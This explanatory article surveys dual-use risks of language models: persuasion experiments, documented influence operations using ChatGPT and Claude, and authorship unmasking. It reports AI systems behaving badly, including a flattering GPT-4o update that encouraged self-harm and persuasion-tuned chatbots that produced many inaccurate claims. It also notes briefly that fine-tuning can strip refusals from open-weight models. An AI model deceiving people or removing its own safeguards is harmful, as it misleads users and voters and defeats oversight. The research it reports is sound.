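# Dual-use risks of text generation: synthetic misinformation, harmful know-how and the loss of anonymous authorship

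## What makes text generation a dual-use technology?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text, so it can also write text, answer questions and analyse other people's writing. People use such programs to draft letters, work through a chemistry textbook or tidy a manuscript. The same programs can produce misleading articles, pass on dangerous know-how and help someone find out who wrote an anonymous post. A tool or ability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The harmful uses of text generation are hard to remove because they seldom depend on a separate feature that a developer could leave out.

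### How a model learns to write, and to refuse

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar, organic chemistry and the style of angry letters without anyone programming them in, because they make the next word easier to predict.

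Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. At this stage they also train it to refuse requests that look harmful, but the model mostly retains the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

Training a model either to comply fully or to refuse works poorly for dual-use requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for identical technical information, one worded neutrally and one more suspiciously. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, the same OpenAI team used a training reward of *h × s*, where *h* measures how helpful an answer is and *s* measures how well it keeps to the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A detailed dangerous answer therefore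 receives no reward, however helpful it is, while a general answer, or a refusal that points to a safe alternative, can still receive a substantial one. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, a model trained this way gave safer answers to dual-use requests than an otherwise matched model trained to refuse. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same tasks and found models that looked safe on average but still changed their behaviour after a minor rewording.

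All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and users send requests to it. The developer has much less control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user can switch off any filter outside the model. With some further training, a user can also remove the model's refusals, and people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million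 times a month.

Open weights also bring benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, and developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. As Bengio and colleagues note, users can run it on their own machines, which protects their privacy because they don't have to send sensitive text to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

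### Three useful abilities and their other uses

The first dual-use capability is fluent writing. A model can help the secretary of a tenants' association by writing a good letter to the council, polite but cross, in the voice of someone who has lived on the street for thirty years. It can also write forty such letters from forty invented residents for somebody with no connection to the street. False or misleading text written by a model is called synthetic misinformation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

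Broad technical knowledge can also be used to help or to harm. A parent who asks which products under the sink are dangerous together needs an answer that names them, and that answer is equally informative to someone who wants to hurt another person. The potential harm is far greater in microbiology, where a student and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question word for word.

A model's sensitivity to style and personal detail is also dual-use, although it looks more innocent than some other capabilities. To match a rewritten chapter to the rest of a novel, a model must pick up the author's sentence lengths, favourite words and unusual use of commas. An employer with an unsigned complaint and a folder of staff emails can use the same ability to try to identify who wrote the complaint. Models can also draw inferences from small personal details. A model that can tell which city a user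 lives in from a tram line and a school holiday can recommend a nearby dentist, but it can also work out which city a stranger lives in, even if they were careful never to mention an address.

Unmasking an author differs from forging letters or giving dangerous instructions because the harm comes from what the model infers from someone else's text, not from the text it writes. The person harmed may never have used a language model. The output may be only a name, which gives a filter that screens answers for dangerous content very little to detect.

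### What counts as dual use

Definitions of dual use differ widely in what they cover. The European Union's export rules apply the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which excludes most of the cases above. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language-processing research as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful ...". Under this definition, the maker must have intended no harm and the person who reuses the work must intend it.

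That definition leaves out accidental harm. If a translation system reproduces sexist assumptions from its training text, Kaffee and colleagues treat this as a secondary harm and not as dual use. A chatbot that unintentionally misinforms a voter about the date of an election would also fall outside the definition. So would tools whose main purpose is already harmful. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will offend again, which many criminologists would dispute. The definition is deliberately narrow. An earlier one, by Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit, equated dual use with the unintended consequences of research and so missed malicious reuse altogether.

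Less obviously, the definition also excludes "sanction", which is harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation, and counts only "violence". A strict reading would exempt a government that unmasks a critic under its own laws. Yet the checklist for researchers in *Thorny Roses* explicitly covers work that could serve surveillance by companies or governmental institutions. The checklist seems the better guide here, since an anonymous writer often has most to fear from someone acting within the law.

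The checklist grew out of an anonymous survey of language researchers, mostly academics in Europe and North America, in spring 2022. About 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. People who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the field as a whole may have paid even less attention to it. The survey closed months before ChatGPT appeared, and the checklist reflects this. It includes questions about manipulation and surveillance, but its closest question to dangerous know-how is about military application.

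### GPT-2 and the staged release

The first public argument over withholding a language model for fear of misuse was in 2019. On 14 February that year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, saying people might use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

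OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 listed writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition as beneficial uses, and misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam as harmful ones. The harmful uses all involved text the model might write. The announcement did not mention dangerous know-how, which is unsurprising because GPT-2 performed poorly on highly technical material and sometimes described fires burning under water. It did not mention identifying authors either, although OpenAI called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style of whatever text it received.

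A day later, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly, though not entirely, negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. OpenAI itself called the decision an experiment and admitted that other groups could reproduce the work.

In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions while selected partners studied the full model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this was meant to leave time between releases to weigh risks and benefits. The four versions had 124 million weights (February), 355 million (May), 774 million (August) and 1.5 billion (November). OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions. By August OpenAI had spoken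 with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but had not seen anyone do it. However, partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make the model write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. It is hard to say how reassuring the nine months without strong evidence of misuse were, because for most of that time the public had only the weaker versions, and even the full model needed a few tries to produce a good passage. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it could not directly see what people did with a version once they had downloaded it.

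The delay did allow time for study, but a delay can do this only while the weights remain private. According to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

### Compared with what?

OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because many others could already train something similar. Before OpenAI took the last step of releasing the full model, partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

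Researchers now usually call this comparison uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had. Suppose that 46 of 100 people complete a task with a model and a search engine, and that 40 of another 100 complete it with the search engine alone. The uplift is 6 percentage points. Researchers could not work out the model's contribution from the first group's result alone. An uplift study assigns people to the two groups at random so that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in their access to the model. If people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, the measured difference shrinks and the model looks safer than it is.

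Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. "Low uplift" may therefore mean quite different things in two documents.

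The choice of baseline matters at least as much. On the Cornell scale, the full GPT-2 model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version from May, which scored 6.07, but only 0.19 points higher than the version from August. Each release became the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn of the same effect across the industry, where a series of releases that each add little risk beyond what is already available can together increase risk substantially.

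### Counting right and wrong answers

OpenAI also built a detector for GPT-2's output, which caught about 95% of the text from the full model. The company judged this too low for the detector to be used alone, and had said in August that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. A detector that catches 95% of generated texts still misses about one in 20.

Imagine a detector that checks 1,000 essays, of which a model wrote 100 and people wrote 900.

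| | Flagged as machine-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Written by a person | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 90 of 135, or about 67%, so about a third of the essays it flags were written by humans, even though it clears 95% of all human essays.

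Precision also depends on what share of the essays a model wrote. If the same detector checks 10,000 essays and a model wrote only 100 of them, it still finds 90 of those, but it now also flags 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Precision drops to about 15%, even though the detector's error rates have not changed, because there are many more human essays to flag by mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to a system that names the author of an anonymous text. Its operator can raise precision by having it name an author only when the match is very strong, but this lowers recall, because more authors go unidentified. Someone who wants to expose a single critic may not mind low recall, while precision matters most to anyone who is wrongly named.

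## Does AI-written text change what people believe?

The credibility scores that people gave GPT-2's articles in 2019 showed OpenAI how believable the text looked, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how far it moves people. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model in 2024. To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign who sees a message and compare people's opinions afterwards.

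### Ways a model could help a deceiver

A language model could make misleading messages cheaper to produce and let one person put out thousands of them. It could word a single claim in hundreds of ways, so that the messages seem to come from unrelated people. It could also tailor an argument using information about the reader, and answer the reader's objections in a live conversation.

Most of the experiments test tailoring and live conversation, which suit a survey where each participant has one chat and fills in one questionnaire. Researchers have mostly estimated cost savings by calculation. Volume and varied wording are much harder to test in a survey, because any effect would come from seeing the same claim repeatedly from people who seem unconnected. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) name flooding social media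 with generated posts as a channel that their experiments leave open. Records of real influence operations are a better place to look for such effects.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

An early experiment tested whether a language model could replace a propagandist's human writers. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, took real propaganda articles on six topics and had GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, write articles making the same points. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), each American respondent first said how much they agreed with four of the six claims without reading anything, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims.

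Without reading an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions and removed the weaker articles, GPT-3's output was at least as persuasive as the originals.

Few people have a settled view on who promised money for a wall, so an article that asserts an answer, with nothing beside it to contradict it, may be all they have to go on. This may help explain why a single article produced a rise as large as 19 points. The comparison between the model and the propagandists is more reliable than the size of either effect, and it showed that a deceiver using the model could already get nearly the same result with far less work.

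### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported a much larger set of experiments on conversation. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, using 19 models and 707 British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the chatbot's position than people who had no such conversation.

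A chat with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, which made the chat 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the chat was 52% more persuasive. This may be partly because the chats, which lasted nine minutes on average, contained far more argument than the message.

The team then varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant. To check accuracy, they used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

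| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | +1.59 | Higher in larger models, if post-training is the same |
| Personal details about the participant | +0.43 | – |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
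| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but had different post-training, and the difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Personalization had even less effect, never adding as much as a point. Depending on the experiment, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes nine further facts such as age, gender and party. However, people can state their reasons during a conversation, so the test measures only what a chatbot gains from knowing them beforehand. A deceiver who had read years of someone's private messages would know much more than a survey records, and these results provide little evidence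 about that case.

The post-training result matters most for misuse because it means a group with modest resources could build a strong persuader on its own machines. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues worked less well, with no reliable gain.

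Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with long, sympathetic listening.

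The team's explanation is information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions. The explanation is less certain than these figures suggest. Across the eight kinds of instruction, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval around it ran from 0.05 to 0.99. An instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone and structure, not only the number of facts it gives.

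### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings the team could identify, the effect rose to 15.9 points from an average of 9.4, and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. A typical conversation in those settings contained 22 claims, six or seven of them inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

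The study did not find that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also gave no extra persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to supply more facts probably runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

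This is convenient for deceivers, but it may be the more worrying result for everyone else, because a campaign that doesn't intend to lie could still spread synthetic misinformation by tuning its chatbot for persuasion. Vargiu and Nai, writing about an experiment on voters in *Nature*, pointed out that chatbots spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly told to remain truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbots in that experiment made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*.

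Readers' own judgment offers little protection against false claims. In a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

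### Chatbots against advertisements and experts

A chatbot's uplift should be measured against what a campaign can already do without one. In early 2025 that comparison was reassuring. Chen and colleagues had 5,198 people either chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for undocumented immigrants or watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, which earlier research had found unusually effective. Both raised support by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had no advantage over real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human made no difference.

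Chatbots and the advertisement were no longer equally persuasive when Chen, Kalla and Le repeated their study with newer models and 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. On immigration, conversations with four chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, while the advertisement raised it by 13.5. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with the 0-to-100 scores of the British experiments. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but that comparison is less reliable because a technical fault had turned the advertisement into a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples.

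In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect and Grok 4 the smallest, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. Safety training did little to restrain the models. The researchers found one refusal in thousands of conversations, when Claude presented both sides of the argument instead.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against more skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they matched participants in live text chats with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points and randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2. Of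 the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The team then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts but were not measurably more persuasive. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

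So the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity, which fits the earlier finding on information density, though imperfectly. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their chatbots the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, to use facts and evidence, and it brought no overall gain. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect almost by half, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied most on sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts either. Those that suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, did produce larger shifts, although a chatbot may simply suggest action to people it has already persuaded.

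Both results can be right. Newer models already write several hundred words per conversation without being asked, far more than a human could type, so telling them to add more evidence may do little except displace everything else.

### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can argue people out of beliefs as well as into them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The result was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts would not change them. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the method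 worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to a human.

However, the same method can also promote false beliefs, because whoever writes the model's instructions decides which side it argues. A later paper, also led by Costello, gives its finding in its title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

Chatbots that take no side can leave voters better informed. According to Macdonald (2026), the Toronto researcher Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to discuss their own priorities with a voting-advice chatbot, and found large effects on their knowledge. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide, and others an ordinary digital guide, around the November 2024 election. The chatbot's users answered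 detailed questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident, but the two groups reported no clear difference in whether or how they voted. That result comes from a real election, but it is poor evidence about persuasion because BallotBot was not designed to persuade.

### From a survey answer to a vote

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could sway voters in the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before their election, and a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).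 That is roughly four times the usual effect of a political advertisement but well below the shifts on policy questions, as one would expect when people already know the candidates. The chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own side's supporters to vote and to discourage the other side's, but Gizmodo notes that they largely failed.

Text can change what people think without changing what they do, and the reverse. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

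The chatbots that changed the most minds differed from those that gathered the most petition signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the comparison could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. Still, a campaign that wants its own supporters to act may get more from a chatbot than studies of opinion suggest. This may not extend to voting, which usually takes longer than signing a petition.

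Persuasion also fades. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after some weeks, according to PsyPost. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the effect remained after five weeks for both their chatbot and their video, so on that evidence chatbots' effects don't last longer. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whom debaters, canvassers and AI had tried to persuade, in most cases about ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In a separate experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the canvassers had, but when the team offered another £1 some months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had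 a detectable effect on donations.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, so they gave the kind of attention that campaigns struggle to get. In the *Nature* experiment, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Chen and colleagues build their framework on this point. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and laboratory studies measure only the second step. Including the cost of getting people into a conversation, they estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. The chatbot looks cheaper, but a campaign with more money can buy more advertisements more easily than it can find more people who want to discuss policy with a chatbot. These estimates date from when chatbots and advertisements were equally persuasive, so the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter may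 be lower today.

In a survey around the 2024 British general election, the UK AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. If each of those voters had one persuasive conversation on the eve of the election and moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion across the whole electorate would shift by about 1.7 points. If the conversations took place ten months earlier and only 1.9 points of the effect remained, the shift would be about a quarter of a point.

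Even the larger figure assumes that all the chatbots argue for the same side. Each participant in the experiments heard only one side of an issue, while a voter in a real campaign hears both. If the two parties had equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, but not if one side had a much better model or if the company behind a popular chatbot quietly chose which positions the chatbot would argue for.

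## What have deceptive campaigns done with generated text?

An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to change what a public believes or does. The researchers who tested AI persuasion paid people to read articles or chat. People running real operations have to find an audience, and in most documented cases they did this badly.

### A propaganda site that switched to a language model

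The best measurements come from DCWeekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. At first its operators copied articles word for word, mainly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From 20 September 2023 they instead used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the stories. According to one note, the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Other notes contained importance scores for source stories, which the operators probably used to choose what to publish.

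For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published from April to November 2023. After its switch to generated text, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The comparison excludes a two-month lull just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers can't rule out that the operators made another change at the same time, such as hiring staff.

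They also report that the site's topics became more diverse, but this result is weaker. Their measure averages how many topics each article mixes, which could rise even if the site as a whole covered the same topics as before. The shift towards guns and crime is clearer, and it remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Wack and colleagues tested quality by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. The two sets were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which GPT-3 nearly matched human propagandists, but here the operators chose the model, the instructions and the articles.

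The rewritten news probably served mostly to make DCWeekly look like a working newspaper, so that the operation could plant more than a dozen invented stories there, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The story spread because people who already had followers passed it on.

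### Four operations from 2026

AI companies are now a main source of evidence about deceptive campaigns, because they can see what customers ask their models to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they are not a representative sample. The report rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One, the lowest, is for content confined to a single community on one platform.

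The largest output came from LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. In mid-2025 it registered web addresses for about 70 fake local news sites within ten weeks. It used Claude to write some articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The agency published the articles under the names of invented reporters and promoted them through 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. Anthropic thinks the politics depended on who was paying. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

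An operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and asked for scripts and posts that would read like a local journalist's work. Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had set up in 2017, broadcast the material daily on FM. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the president, and score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four.

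The third case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operators promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel, whose website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments promoting the site on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and instructed it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. ChatGPT wrote none of the website itself. Most of the posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

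The fourth operation targeted far fewer people. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators used Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, and compiled profiles of people in Iran that included their arrest histories. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on a scale that measures how far content spreads, so the rating is a poor measure of the danger to Iranians who confide in such an account.

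The other operations in Anthropic's report varied just as much:

| Operator | What Claude produced | Where it appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50, mostly praising a minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| A technology company in Istanbul | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news, invented dossiers on Malaysian politics | X and a fake news site | Two |
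| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 stories | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, invented personas, posts in several languages | Iranian messaging platforms and foreign social media | Three |

A campaign can be placed in a higher category without reaching more people. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience.

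Google's reporting focuses more on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models, but that phrase refers to their work in general, not propaganda in particular.

### Writing for chatbots to read

A deceiver who can't attract readers may try to reach them through a chatbot by planting articles online. A developer may collect the articles as pretraining data, or a chatbot with web search may find them while answering a question. If the chatbot repeats their false claims, they reach someone who asked about the subject and has some reason to trust the reply.

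The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, but the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the articles were intended for language models.

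In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral questions, while others assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. The four chatbots they tested repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The references appeared mainly in answers on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so searches turned up few other sources.

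The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to push, and some of its prompts were written as if by a user who wanted propaganda. Its 33% is therefore a reasonable measure of bad cases but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet such claims. Neither audit shows that the network changed what a model learned in pretraining, since a chatbot could give the same answer after finding the article through search. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, reliable outlets could help by publishing on neglected subjects, and chatbot developers could help by having their models cite fewer unknown sites.

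### The 2026 midterms and errors without a deceiver

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Chinese operators tried to join an existing American debate about data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the campaign to accounts probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and it rated the activity Category One.

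In November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These results should not be attributed to the Chinese campaign, since hardly anyone had seen its posts and opponents had their own complaints about bills, water and air pollution. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. Its evidence about the accounts may be sound, but it does not show that the wider opposition was manufactured.

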